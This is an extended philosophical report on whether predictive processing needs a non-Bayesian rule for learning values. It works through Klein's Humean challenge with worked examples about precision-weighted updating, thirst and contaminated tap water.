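# Learning values in predictive processing: whether Bayesian updating is enough

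## Prediction, belief and desire in predictive processing

Predictive processing is a family of theories in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) describes them as theories on which an organism's brain and body implement a layered predictive model of its environment to keep prediction error low. Prediction error is the mismatch between the sensory input the model predicts and the input that arrives. The idea began as an account of perception, but its more ambitious supporters now apply it to the whole mind, including what people want and why they act.

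A thirsty person expects to drink from her kitchen tap, and does. The next day she learns that the water is contaminated, so she buys bottled water instead. In everyday terms, she has a new belief about the tap water and perhaps a new preference as well. The strongest versions of predictive processing have no preferences over and above expectations, so on those versions the change must be in an expectation, such as "when I am thirsty, I drink from the tap". That expectation should then change by Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) discuss a similar case in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* while presenting an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein, and they think Bayesian updating is the wrong rule for values. Whether they are right depends largely on what the terms mean.

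### Models, priors and errors

Predictive processing starts with a generative model, which describes in probabilities how hidden states of the world produce sensory observations. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) divides this model into two parts. The prior is the probability of each hidden state before the current evidence is considered, and the likelihood is the probability of an observation given a hidden state. Gershman adds that the brain need only compute as if it had such a model, and may not represent it explicitly anywhere.

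For the woman at the tap, the hidden state is whether the supply is contaminated and the observation might be a cloudy glass. Bayes' rule combines the two parts into a posterior, the probability of the state once the observation is in:

posterior = (likelihood × prior) / (overall probability of the observation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives contamination a prior probability of 1 per cent, that a contaminated supply runs cloudy 90 per cent of the time, and that a clean one does so 5 per cent of the time. One cloudy glass then raises the probability of contamination to about 15 per cent (0.009 divided by 0.0585).

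That calculation does not involve prediction error. *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* (Wiese and Metzinger, 2017) explains the link in terms of how much computation exact inference requires. The same sensory effect can have any number of causes, and computing the exact posterior over all of them is often intractable. Reducing prediction error takes less computation and gives roughly the same result. The brain starts with an estimate of the hidden cause, uses it to predict the input, compares the prediction with the actual input, adjusts the estimate, and repeats the process. The first estimate can be quite bad without doing much harm. Over the long run, on this account, the procedure approximates exact Bayesian inference.

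How far should a given error move the estimate? That depends on precision, the inverse of the variance. A narrow bell curve has high precision and a wide one has low precision. When the hidden quantity is a number, and the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), Bayes' rule comes down to a weighted average:

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × observation) / (prior precision + data precision)

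*Perceptual multistability* (2025), a review of how psychiatric conditions affect the perception of ambiguous figures, gives the same formula in a different form. The posterior mean equals the prior mean plus a fraction of the prediction error, and that fraction is the data precision divided by the sum of the prior and data precisions.

Suppose that the quantity is the woman's hydration on some arbitrary scale. Her model has a prior mean of 10, the signal from her body reads 4, and the data precision is 1. The prediction error is therefore −6. If the prior precision is also 1, she splits the difference:

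(1 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 2 = 7

If the prior precision is 100, she gets:

(100 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 101 ≈ 9.94

The error and the rule are the same in both cases, but the estimate hardly moves in the second. Enough evidence can still shift a high-precision prior. A hundred independent readings of 4, all of the same unchanging quantity and each with a precision of 1, would lower the second estimate to 7 as well. Only infinite precision would make a Gaussian prior completely insensitive to evidence.

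### Two ways to remove an error

With her estimate at 9.94, nearly all of the mismatch remains, because the model predicts a reading close to 10 and the actual reading from her body is still 4. But she can also change the reading by drinking.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press describe two ways to remove a prediction error: revising the prediction to match the world, or changing the world to match the prediction. Active inference is the branch of predictive processing that uses the second to extend the theory from perception to action. In an example that Wiese and Metzinger take from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the brain detects a fall in blood sugar, which produces prediction errors. The body can remove these errors by breaking down fat, or the person can find something sweet to eat. The same mechanism explains both responses, and in both the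 brain keeps its prediction instead of revising it to expect low blood sugar.

Precision determines how the brain resolves a prediction error. If the prediction has little weight relative to the evidence, the brain revises it. If the prediction has a lot of weight, the error persists until action removes it, and theorists call this kind of prediction a stubborn prior. Yon and colleagues point out that the weighting is zero-sum, since giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction precise enough to drive action is therefore a poor guide to the current state of the world.

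### Direction of fit and the Humean theory

Philosophers have an older vocabulary for the same contrast. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that if it doesn't match the world, the belief should change. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the world should change instead. Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, uses rain to illustrate how different attitudes to the same proposition lead to different behaviour. Someone who believes that it is raining picks up an umbrella, while someone who desires rain leaves the umbrella and might complain about the heat or put money into cloud seeding.

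"Belief" in the Bayesian literature does not map straight onto belief in this sense. A Bayesian belief is only a probability distribution over some set of states. As Junker and colleagues note, whether such a distribution is revised to fit the world or leads the agent to change the world to fit it depends on the decision-making system around it, including the relative precisions. When a modeller writes that an agent has a "prior belief" that it will be well hydrated, that state could be working as either a belief or a desire. Ordinary beliefs also tend to be all-or-nothing, as Dewhurst observes, while the states in these models come in degrees.

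Direction of fit is a distinction between roles. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, makes a further claim about which mental states fill those roles. As Junker and colleagues state it, explaining an action taken as a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. On this view, believing that there is water in the tap is not enough to get the woman out of her chair; she also has to want a drink. "Desire" here covers drives and urges but also approval, preference and the judgement that an action would be reasonable or dutiful, so a Humean needn't hold that people act only on appetite.

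In *Beyond desire* (2020), Andy Clark defends an anti-Humean position that accepts the two directions of fit but denies that they belong to two kinds of state. He argues that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape the brain's predictions, some of which can bring about actions, and that a single construct plays both roles. Klein had argued the other side in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), maintaining that purely predictive models face a serious problem in accounting for motivation at all. Yon and colleagues are also more or less on the Humean side, since they think cognitive science still needs the distinction between belief and desire. They count patterns of activity in sensory and reward systems as belief-like and desire-like states, so their version of the distinction doesn't depend on sentences in the head or on anything a person could report.

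### Learning to value something

A person may want a thing for itself (final value) or for what it leads to (instrumental value). Gershman's discussion of information includes an example of instrumental value. An agent that plans over several steps will often give something up to reduce its uncertainty before it commits, even if its utility function (the score it gives to outcomes) has no term for information. Its preference for information comes from the planning. Our drinker might likewise check the water company's notices each morning without caring about the notices themselves.

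Instrumental values change when beliefs change, which limits what the tap example can show. Both before and after the news, she wants water that will quench her thirst without making her ill. She has only learned that the tap no longer supplies it, and Bayesian updating is well suited to learning things of that sort. Junker and colleagues say the Humean handles the case by updating a desire, so that shop-bought drinks become strongly preferable to tap water. That seems to concede more than a Humean has to, because the new preference follows from an old desire and a new belief. The example is still a problem for a theory that has only expectations. In such a theory, the state that takes her to the tap is itself an expectation, which must be firm enough to make her act but still open to revision by the news.

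A change in final value looks different. Suppose she had drunk the water, fallen ill, and from then on found the taste revolting, even after the company had cleaned the pipes and she was sure the water was safe. Or suppose she had bought mineral water as a second best and gradually come to like it for its own sake. Her beliefs about consequences don't account for either change, and a theory of value learning should be judged by whether it explains cases like these.

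"Value learning" here means the process by which an agent acquires or changes its own preferences. Some writers use the phrase for inferring what somebody else wants from what they say and do. Bayesian methods are an obvious choice for that problem, since another person's preferences are hidden states of the world like any other, but it does not follow that an agent acquires its own preferences by Bayesian inference. Value learning in the sense used here also excludes finding out what one already wants, which is easy to confuse with coming to want something new.

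### What makes a rule non-Bayesian

The dispute is about rules of change, so it needs a criterion for when a rule counts as Bayesian. According to Gershman, the central claim of the Bayesian brain hypothesis is that agents are consistent, meaning they turn their priors into posteriors in accordance with Bayes' rule. The hypothesis doesn't specify which priors and likelihoods any individual has, so someone with a peculiar prior can still be Bayesian. For example, a person who starts out nearly certain that all tap water is poisonous can update correctly for years and still avoid it.

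A rule can also be approximate and still be Bayesian. This matters because almost every realistic model is approximate. In variational inference, the method behind most work in predictive processing, the modeller chooses a manageable family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The result is exact if the family contains the true posterior; otherwise it is inaccurate, sometimes systematically. In Gershman's example, a model infers a person's height and weight from their gender but treats the two as independent, so its answer omits any relationship between them.

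Approximations can fail more severely than that. *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* (2026) concerns a model of learning in which higher levels control how fast the lower ones change. The model's designers derived its updates, which take the form of precision-weighted prediction errors, from a variational approximation. One of these updates can produce a negative precision, which is impossible because precision is the inverse of variance and a variance must be positive. The paper traces the fault to the derivation and modifies the approximation to remove it. The old version was still computing an approximate posterior, though badly in some circumstances, so it would be odd to say that it followed a different principle of learning.

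The form of an update equation does not show what kind of learning it describes. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) says that each basic step of predictive coding changes the estimate by a learning rate times the prediction error, and describes the framework as formally equivalent to Bayesian inference. This equivalence holds only under certain conditions. If the learning rate equals the data precision divided by the sum of the data and prior precisions, one step from 10 gives the 7 and the 9.94 of the hydration example. If the rate is an arbitrary constant between 0 and 1 and the step is repeated on the same reading, the estimate converges to 4 and the prior no longer has any effect. Rules for learning from reward have the same form but use a different error.

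A rule is non-Bayesian when something other than the prior, the likelihood and the evidence, such as how good the outcome was, helps set the size or direction of the change it makes. An approximate rule is different because the posterior is still the right answer, and one can ask how far the rule missed it. Suppose two people with identical models drink from the same unfamiliar spring and receive identical evidence. Only one comes away wanting more, because the drink was good for that person and not for the other. Goodness is not among the probabilities in their models, so Bayesian updating did not produce the difference.

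A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that pleasure is itself an observation, so the two did not have the same evidence. That may be right, but it would only show that their models have learned what pleases them. A further argument is needed to show that they therefore want it.

This report examines the thesis that predictive processing needs a non-Bayesian rule for changing values to explain both how expectations move people to act and how people come to value new things. Klein raised the challenge in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Junker and colleagues follow him in concluding that "value learning needs a non-Bayesian updating rule". They apply this conclusion even to newer models, which score plans by a quantity called expected free energy and store preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the environment.

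## How prior expectations are said to motivate action

Klein challenges theories in which expectations, rather than desires, motivate action. A simple bodily movement shows how an expectation could do this.

### From a prediction to a movement

On the predictive account, when a man is about to raise his arm, his brain first predicts the sensations of an arm already in the air. The important ones are proprioceptive, meaning they come from muscles and joints and carry information about the body's position. The prediction is false while his arm still hangs at his side. As Yon and colleagues describe the theory, the brain then uses the body's reflexes to make the prediction true.

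Suppose the hidden quantity is the angle of the man's arm. His brain predicts 90 degrees, the signal from his muscles reads 0, and the estimate is a weighted average of the two, as in the hydration example. If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the signal has a precision of 99, the estimate drops to 0.9 degrees. The man no longer predicts a raised arm, so he doesn't move. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate stays at 89.1 degrees, almost 90 degrees away from the signal. Reflex arcs then close this gap. These are loops from sensors in a muscle to the spinal cord and back, as in the knee jerk, and they contract the muscle until the signal matches the prediction, without a separate command to lift the arm.

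*The Problems with Prediction*, an article on how much of the mind the theory can explain, applies the same principle to walking to the cafeteria. The walker predicts the sights, sounds and touches of the walk, and moves so that they occur.

Bodily needs work in a similar way. A model that predicts a core temperature of 37 degrees registers an error when the body cools. Shivering reduces the error, and putting on a coat reduces it further. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that an organism may keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine. If the expectation changed to fit the evidence, a starving animal would come to predict starvation and have no error to motivate it to look for food. An optimistic prior is a stubborn prior whose content is good for the agent.

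No reflex puts food in the stomach, however. Van de Cruys and colleagues fill the gap with planning as inference, in which the agent assumes that it will observe the favourable outcome and works back to the behaviour most likely to produce it. In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to plans:

probability of the plan, given a meal = (probability of a meal, given the plan × prior probability of the plan) / (overall probability of a meal)

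Suppose an agent gets a meal nine times in ten if it goes to the kitchen and one time in ten if it stays in bed, and the two plans are equally probable beforehand. Once the agent assumes that it will get a meal, the probability that it goes to the kitchen is 0.9. The agent therefore predicts that it will go, and this prediction breaks down into more detailed ones about footsteps and muscle tension, until they are specific enough for reflexes to carry out.

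### The case for a single kind of state

This account is attractive because it explains perception and action with one kind of state and one process. Perception and action differ only in where the precision lies. Even Yon and colleagues, who reject the wider theory, call its treatment of motor commands elegant and accept that people reach their goals through processes that reduce error.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also think their theory explains more than ordinary psychology does. "She gives to charity because she wants to be charitable" is close to circular, and it doesn't explain where the want came from. They claim that their theory can explain where goals come from and why people give them up. In their example, a child sees herself as a maths whizz, which works as a goal until she discovers that she isn't that good at maths. She then lowers her expectation, and something goal-like has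 become belief-like. But a Humean can easily describe the case differently. The girl wanted to be good at maths and believed that she was, and she gave up the belief but may well still have the desire.

Some of the experimental support for the claim that expectations motivate action comes from placebo studies. Confident expectations of pain relief have effects as far down as the spinal cord, and these effects vary when experimenters change how confident people are. This is good evidence that expectations affect the body and that the effects depend on the expectations' precision, but weaker evidence about motivation. A patient in pain presumably wants relief all along, so a link between confidence and relief doesn't show that wanting relief consists in expecting it.

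### The dark room

If people act only to reduce prediction error, they should be content to spend their lives in a dark, silent room. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone explain why it does not help to answer that they would get hungry and leave: hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and predicting, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The theory has to explain why reducing error would make him get up.

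Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the objection in 2012. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives what has become the standard answer, which is that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of "surprise". In this literature, the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives it, which is different from the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* borrows an example from Clark in which a magician's audience gasps at an elephant on stage, even though elephants are not so improbable at magic shows.

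Suppose a person's model gives a typical day's sensations a probability of 1 in 8 and a day in total darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024. The typical day then carries 3 bits of surprise and the dark day carries 10. Leaving a dark room therefore reduces this person's surprise, even though the room is monotonous. A different model would give a different result. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark. For the same reason, *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* argues that "optimistic" is the wrong word for these priors, since an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to sit in one.

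Sun and Firestone accept that this answer lets a theory of error reduction explain why someone would leave the room, but they worry that it would let the theory explain anything. They compare this with a dispute between the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought reinforcement could explain human behaviour, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it would fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in self-prediction. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory.

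The standard answer counts some aversions as prior beliefs. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives "an aversion to hypoglycaemia or dehydration" as an example of an innate prior belief. A Humean would say that an aversion is already a desire to avoid something, so a desire still explains the action even if we call it a belief.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the theory is highly testable. They say that once a modeller has specified an organism, its niche and the initial expectations it needs to stay alive, everything else must follow from reducing long-term error. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues also appeal to the long term, and argue that an agent that has to keep error low far into the future does better if it learns how its surroundings work, even if learning raises error for a while. Their formal score for plans, expected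 free energy, therefore counts expected information gain (how far new observations are likely to shift the agent's beliefs) in a plan's favour, so a plan to stay in a room with nothing left to discover gains nothing on this measure.

Sun and Firestone had already objected that many things people leave dark rooms to do, such as riding roller coasters and reading poetry, don't seem to reduce error even in the long run. Seth and colleagues answer "In the details, perhaps not" to the question of whether their approach will eventually explain these activities. They don't count this as a failure, because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing models, and experiments can refute only the models.

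These replies are reasonable for bodily needs and for curiosity. Physiology fixes a healthy range for blood glucose independently of how anyone behaves, so a modeller can write down the prior first and check the behaviour afterwards. For charity, the prior seems to have no source except the behaviour it is meant to explain. Van de Cruys and colleagues use charity as their example but don't derive the prior for it from an organism and its niche. Without such a derivation, the charge of triviality seems right for cases like this.

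### Choosing between options

Junker and colleagues report Klein's argument that an agent with no measure of value faces an intractable choice among the many things it could do outside the room. Such an agent needs long conditional predictions, of the form "when conditions A, B and C hold, I will do D". Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the day is hot and whether the shop is open, have 1,024 combinations, and the agent might need to choose a different drink in each. An agent with separate values and probabilities could manage with far fewer numbers, at least if the conditions affect the value of a drink independently of one another.

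Planning as inference partly addresses this, because it ranks plans by how likely they are to produce an assumed outcome. But suppose the woman at the tap can stay at home and be 95 per cent sure of a glass of boiled water, or go to a café and have a 60 per cent chance of her favourite lemonade. She should stay at home if the assumed outcome is that she drinks something, but go out if it is that she drinks lemonade. The calculation doesn't settle which outcome to assume. A modeller could assign three quarters of the assumption to lemonade and one quarter to water, but these numbers would represent how much she likes each drink, not how often she gets it. Models that store preferred outcomes separately encode such preferences openly.

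In *Predictive Processing* (2020), an unpublished letter, Klein adds a worry about speed. Someone facing a lion needs an answer quickly. In standard versions of the theory, the higher levels of the brain receive only an error signal, and a signal that carries little information takes many rounds to produce an answer. Klein compares this to feeding a fussy toddler who rejects kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite, without indicating what they would eat. A richer error signal needs fewer rounds, but it can end up carrying as much information as the original sensory data, and then the brain might as well have passed on the data. Klein accepts that prediction is sometimes worth the trade-off, for example in motor control. His point has less to do with desire than the others do, since a brain with separate desires would face the same trade-off if its perception ran on error signals.

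Ties between equally good options raise a different problem. Suppose two identical glasses of water are within reach, one 30 degrees to the woman's left and the other 30 degrees to her right. If she predicts both reaches with equal precision, and her brain averages them as it averages Gaussian estimates, she will reach for the empty space between the glasses. A distribution with two peaks avoids this, but her brain still needs a way to select one peak. Random noise in the nervous system would be enough. Humeans also need a way to break ties, because two equally strong desires don't determine which glass she reaches for, so ties alone don't favour either theory.

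The theories differ over what is true of her afterwards. A Humean can say that she took the left-hand glass without ever wanting it more than the right-hand one. But if the strength of a desire is the precision of a prediction, the left-hand prediction must have become stronger, and she seems to have acquired a preference just by picking. The predictive theorist's best answer is probably that her high-level prediction is only that she will drink, which is neutral between the glasses, and that the noise affects a low-level prediction about her arm.

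### Dread and long shots

People often expect what they don't want. In *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, Ransom and Fazelpour describe someone who walks past the same yard every day. On about one day in twenty, an unfriendly Doberman is out and rushes at the fence. The walker always checks the yard, even though the dog probably isn't there, because being startled is so unpleasant. The example is about attention, but the walker might cross the road to avoid the house for the same reason.

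The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, replying to Ransom and Fazelpour, attributes the walker's vigilance to uncertainty. If she knew that the dog came out on exactly every twentieth day, she would have no reason to look on the other nineteen. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because a friendly cat that appeared on the same irregular schedule would be just as unpredictable, and she wouldn't cross the road to avoid it. Hohwy also says that an agent can learn that some mistakes have worse consequences than others. In predictive terms, those consequences must themselves be some kind of error, presumably the jolt that takes her heart rate and breathing out of their expected range. This does distinguish the dog from the cat, which wouldn't give her that jolt.

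The appeal to precision is less helpful with a patient who has had the same painful dental treatment many times. She can predict the pain and the racing heart in detail, yet she dreads them. If high precision were enough to turn a prediction into a motive, her confident prediction of pain would make her seek the pain out. Van de Cruys and colleagues can answer that only some predictions can engage the body, above all precise proprioceptive ones, and that a prediction of pain at three o'clock is not among them. This is a fair answer, but it means that whether a prediction works as a desire depends on its place in the system as well as its precision.

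Long shots are the reverse of dread, because the person wants an outcome she doesn't expect. Suppose someone applies for a job she thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of getting. If a firm prediction of success drove her to apply, a rejection should astonish her, but it doesn't. Her forecast and whatever motivated her to apply are evidently different states, or at least different predictions.

Yon and colleagues find similar separations in clinical research. Some people with drug addictions expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel compelled to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A predictive theorist can say that the addicted person makes two consistent predictions, that she will take the drug and that she won't enjoy it. The theorist must still explain why the first prediction moves her to act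 when so many other predictions about her own future do not.

### What sets precision

The usual answer is that the motivating prediction has higher precision, so the theory must explain where precision comes from. Van de Cruys and colleagues list several sources. Some predictions about the state of the body are precise from birth. Others gain precision through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, as when children take on their parents' expectations. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh the expectation of food. People also favour activities in which they reduce error faster than they expected, which is another reason to prefer a rich environment to an empty room.

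In perception, precision tracks reliability, so a noisy signal gets less weight. A starving person's prediction that she will be well fed is not at all reliable, so it should get very little weight. Van de Cruys and colleagues acknowledge that agents begin with an "initially unwarranted level of confidence" that favourable outcomes are attainable. For glucose, they can explain this confidence by natural selection, since animals that gave up on food left fewer descendants. The explanation does not extend so easily to goals that people acquire during their lives. A child hears many expectations from her parents and turns only some of them into goals.

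Their appeal to attainability doesn't solve the problem either. They hold that whether an expectation works as a goal or as a belief depends crucially on the agent's confidence that its actions can bring about the expected state. But a carpenter can be entirely confident that she can hit her own thumb with a hammer without having any tendency to do so. Something has to give one attainable outcome more weight than another. If outcomes are weighted by how good they would be for her, then the theory has a measure of value after all, and value influences action through precision.

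A defender could accept this and still deny that there are any desires, arguing that the weighting is a parameter of the model and not a further mental state. That may fairly describe the innate cases, but it is less convincing for the hunger striker, who could state and argue about her reasons for refusing food.

### Desires as counterfactual predictions

In *Beyond desire*, Clark answers these difficulties by making the predictions more varied. As Junker and colleagues report his view, a desire is a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. The brain treats the counterfactual situation as if it were already the case, which produces an error, and action removes the error by bringing the situation about. On this view, desires are "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", and their motivational force depends on their relative precision.

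The job applicant is much less of a problem for this theory. She can forecast a rejection and also predict what she would experience if she applied and got an interview. These predictions don't conflict, because only the second is conditional on how she acts. The theory can also appeal to predictions over different time-scales. A prediction that she will have a career in medicine can persist for a decade and shape shorter-term predictions about this year's exams and this evening's reading, until some are specific enough to move her hand across a page. Each prediction has features of a belief, since it specifies what would follow from acting, and of a desire, since it helps to bring that about.

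The difficulty is that people can confidently predict the results of many actions they don't take. The woman at the tap knows that she could drink if she filled the glass, and she knows equally well that the glass would break if she dropped it. Clark needs precision to explain why her brain makes only the first prediction come true, so his theory also has to explain what sets precision. It does add a clear separation between forecasting an outcome and working towards it.

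A second approach starts from the functions of a motivating state. Philosophers of action commonly list three: starting an action, guiding it towards a goal, and controlling it by correcting mistakes along the way. Junker and colleagues cite Miller Tate (2021) for an account of motivation in terms of unrevisable predictions, which can plausibly perform all three. Because such a prediction can't be revised, the error persists and the movement starts. The prediction contains a detailed course of sensations, so it specifies how the arm should move. Any departure from that course produces a new error, which the reflexes can correct. Many theories of desire explain less, since saying that someone wanted water doesn't explain how her fingers found the glass.

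Yon and colleagues' main objection concerns the control of movement. A prediction precise enough to move the arm leaves little weight for contrary evidence, so the brain in effect has to stop perceiving the movement until it is over. They think the theory needs this assumption because a single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by her side and that she would like it to be holding a mug. But people do perceive their movements as they make them. If something unexpectedly disturbs a visually guided reach, they adjust it midway, which requires accurate information about where the hand is.

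Clark would presumably reply that one prediction is about where the hand is and another is about where it would be. Yon and colleagues anticipate a reply like this. They point to deep temporal models, in which an agent has predictions about states of the world and separate predictions about the actions it could take, and they would welcome an attempt to identify the two with beliefs and desires. They add that theorists have not taken that step, and that doing so would mean giving up part of the hoped-for unification. They accept that belief and desire could be indistinguishable at some levels of the brain, as might be true in the spinal cord, but argue that this can't be true at every level.

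The two sides are closer than they appear, since Clark allows for states that play different roles, and Yon and colleagues allow that both kinds of state may consist of predictions. They still disagree about whether a difference in role is enough for a difference in kind. Kiverstein and colleagues side with Clark on this, since they find promise in the idea that certain predictions simply take priority over others. But something still has to set those priorities, and the more systematically it tracks what is good for the agent, the less a Humean can object to beyond the vocabulary.

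### Predictions and set points

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with that value and turns on the heating when the room is colder. Engineers call the 20 degrees a set point. People would not normally call it a prediction, especially if the boiler were broken, when the room might stay at 12 degrees all winter while the setting remained at 20. A stubborn prior about blood glucose looks very similar. It has a fixed value and an error signal, and the system reduces the error by changing the quantity it measures.

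Predictive theorists can reply that the similarity is harmless, because the same equations describe both kinds of error reduction and precision comes in degrees. Values then range from ordinary predictions, which errors easily revise, to set points, which errors never revise, with many cases in between. The mathematics is correct, but what selects the value also matters. Observation corrects a mistaken prediction of rain. Where food is scarce, an animal's expected level of food can be wrong for most of its life, but natural selection may still preserve that expectation, despite its inaccuracy, because hungry animals search harder.

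Fixing a prediction does not automatically produce action. If a modeller freezes a purely perceptual system's estimate that a glass is full, the system will just be wrong when the glass is empty. It won't fetch water unless it can also choose actions by their effect on the prediction error. Reflexes do this when a person raises an arm, but getting a drink from the kitchen requires a planner that can look ahead and compare routes to the goal. Besides the fixed prediction, that planner needs accurate, revisable predictions about pipes and shops.

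Whether the fixed value is called a prediction or a set point therefore matters. A prediction should change in response to evidence about what actually happens, at least in the long run. Evidence about how often the agent reaches a set point gives no reason to change it, so a theory with set points needs another explanation of how they change when the water turns out to be contaminated.

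## The conflict between acting on a prior and learning from experience

A set point for hydration is useful in a drought because the drought doesn't change it. But people also have to learn which things are worth drinking, and in a theory that contains only predictions, this learning has to be a change in some prediction. Klein argues in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* that the need for a fixed set point conflicts with the need to learn. His chapter is under embargo in the Australian National University's repository until the end of 2099, so the version below follows Junker and colleagues' account of his argument.

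### The argument in steps

1. If an agent has only predictions, a prediction can move it to act only if the agent doesn't just revise the prediction when the evidence goes against it. The predictions that drive action must therefore be effectively unrevisable.
2. Agents learn that some things are no longer worth pursuing. If they have only predictions, this learning must change the predictions that drive action, so those predictions must be revisable.
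3. Both could be true if some rule revised these predictions when the agent learned that an action was no longer desirable, and left them alone otherwise.
4. Bayesian updating is not such a rule, because it allows any evidence against a prediction to count, including evidence that the agent ought to resist.
5. Exceptions written into the predictions could make the updating selective, but no creature could plausibly have all the exceptions it would need.
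6. A theory with only predictions and Bayesian updating therefore can't explain both action and value learning.

Klein builds on the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). If Lewis is right, a person's wants can change without her forecasts changing, and vice versa.

Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other only if the same prediction has to be firm and revisable at the same time. Most possible replies deny some part of this condition.

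### The contaminated water

Junker and colleagues use the example of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Suppose years of experience support a woman's prediction, and, as the predictive account holds, it is what makes her get up and drink. One morning the water company writes to tell her that her tap water is contaminated. If her prediction is so firm that no contrary evidence can change it, the letter will not change it either, and she will drink the contaminated water.

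If the prediction is instead held weakly enough for the letter to change it, a weekend's hike with an empty bottle could change it too. She would be thirsty for two days without drinking, which is direct evidence against "when I am thirsty, I drink water". She would come home with a weaker tendency to drink, even though she had gone without only because there was no water on the hike.

The letter is also odd evidence because it describes the water, while the prediction is about what she does when she is thirsty. Unless her model already connects contamination with not drinking, she has no reason under Bayes' rule to change the prediction. So the letter should change the prediction but may have no bearing on it, while evidence about what she does when thirsty does bear on it but should not change it.

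A Humean can say that the letter changes what she wants and the hike changes what she expects of hikes. Junker and colleagues count this as an advantage, since her beliefs can keep following the evidence while her desires adapt to the new situation. It is an advantage, but the Humean still needs a rule that explains how reading a letter changes a desire.

### How long thirst changes the expectation

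Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, observe that prediction error accumulates when optimistic predictions fail, and this is supposed to make the agent act. For a Bayesian agent, however, those errors are also evidence against the predictions.

In the earlier hydration example, the woman's prior had a mean of 10 and a precision of 100, and each reading of 4 had a precision of 1. If she finds no water and the readings continue, her expectation after n of them is:

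mean = (100 × 10 + n × 4) / (100 + n)

| Readings of 4 | Expected hydration | Gap between expectation and reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 9.45 | 5.45 |
| 50 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 |

After 100 readings, the gap that should make her look for water has halved. After 500 it has nearly gone, and she has learned to expect thirst. Her expectation would also stay low after the drought ended. If it ended after the hundredth reading, when her precision has risen to 200, she would need 400 readings of 10 to bring her expectation back up to 9.

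A defender could object that hydration goes up and down, whereas the calculation treats all the readings as evidence about one unchanging quantity. A model can separate how hydrated she is now from how hydrated she typically is, and let the readings revise only the first, so that each day starts from 10 again. This stops her expectation from eroding, but only because the typical level is exempt from learning, which amounts to giving it infinite precision. If she can learn the typical level, and her model allows it to drift over time, older evidence counts for less and a run of low readings lowers her expectation even faster.

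Perhaps the prediction that resists revision should be about an action instead of a bodily state. Klein considers this option in a note to his earlier paper on motivation and credits Wolfgang Schwartz with the problem it solves. If perception consists of the brain's best predictions, and people act by predicting the goal state, then they would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it. Someone who predicts only the action can perceive both the problem and her progress accurately. The thirsty woman can predict "I will drink" and still accept a reading of 4. But every hour in which she doesn't drink is evidence against this prediction, so experience would erode it too.

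With a higher prior precision, her expectation would fall more slowly. When each reading has a precision of 1, the number of readings needed to move the expectation halfway to the evidence equals the prior precision. At one reading a minute, that takes less than two hours for a prior precision of 100, about a week for 10,000, and nearly two years for a million. With a precision of a billion, eighty years of unbroken thirst would lower her expectation only from 10 to about 9.76. Step 1 therefore doesn't require infinite precision, and "effectively unrevisable" is the right phrase.

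A prior this precise makes it just as hard for her to learn anything else, at least if the other evidence has a similar precision. If the prior were infinitely precise, she would never learn to expect thirst or learn anything else about the matter.

### Precision that changes with the context

Step 1 needs the prediction to be firm only while it drives an action, so an agent could perhaps learn at one time and act at another. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues did something like this. They first showed an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, they let it act, and it made its observations match what it had learned. The agent could revise its expectations in the first phase, and those same expectations drove its actions in the second. But the experimenters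 decided when to switch, and they showed the agent only the correct solution while it was learning.

An animal has to do this switching itself. Van de Cruys and colleagues think that tuning precision can both create and dissolve goals, and that no goal stays at the top permanently. Yon and colleagues add that giving more weight to the evidence can be adaptive in an unfamiliar environment, or when the world might be about to change quickly. The letter from the water company could be a cue that such a change is coming. When the woman read it, her brain would lower the precision of its prediction about the tap, which would let her revise that prediction.

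For this to work, the brain has to lower the precision of her prediction about the tap without lowering the precision of her prediction about her hydration. If the letter made all of her predictions easier to revise, she would also become more willing to accept being thirsty.

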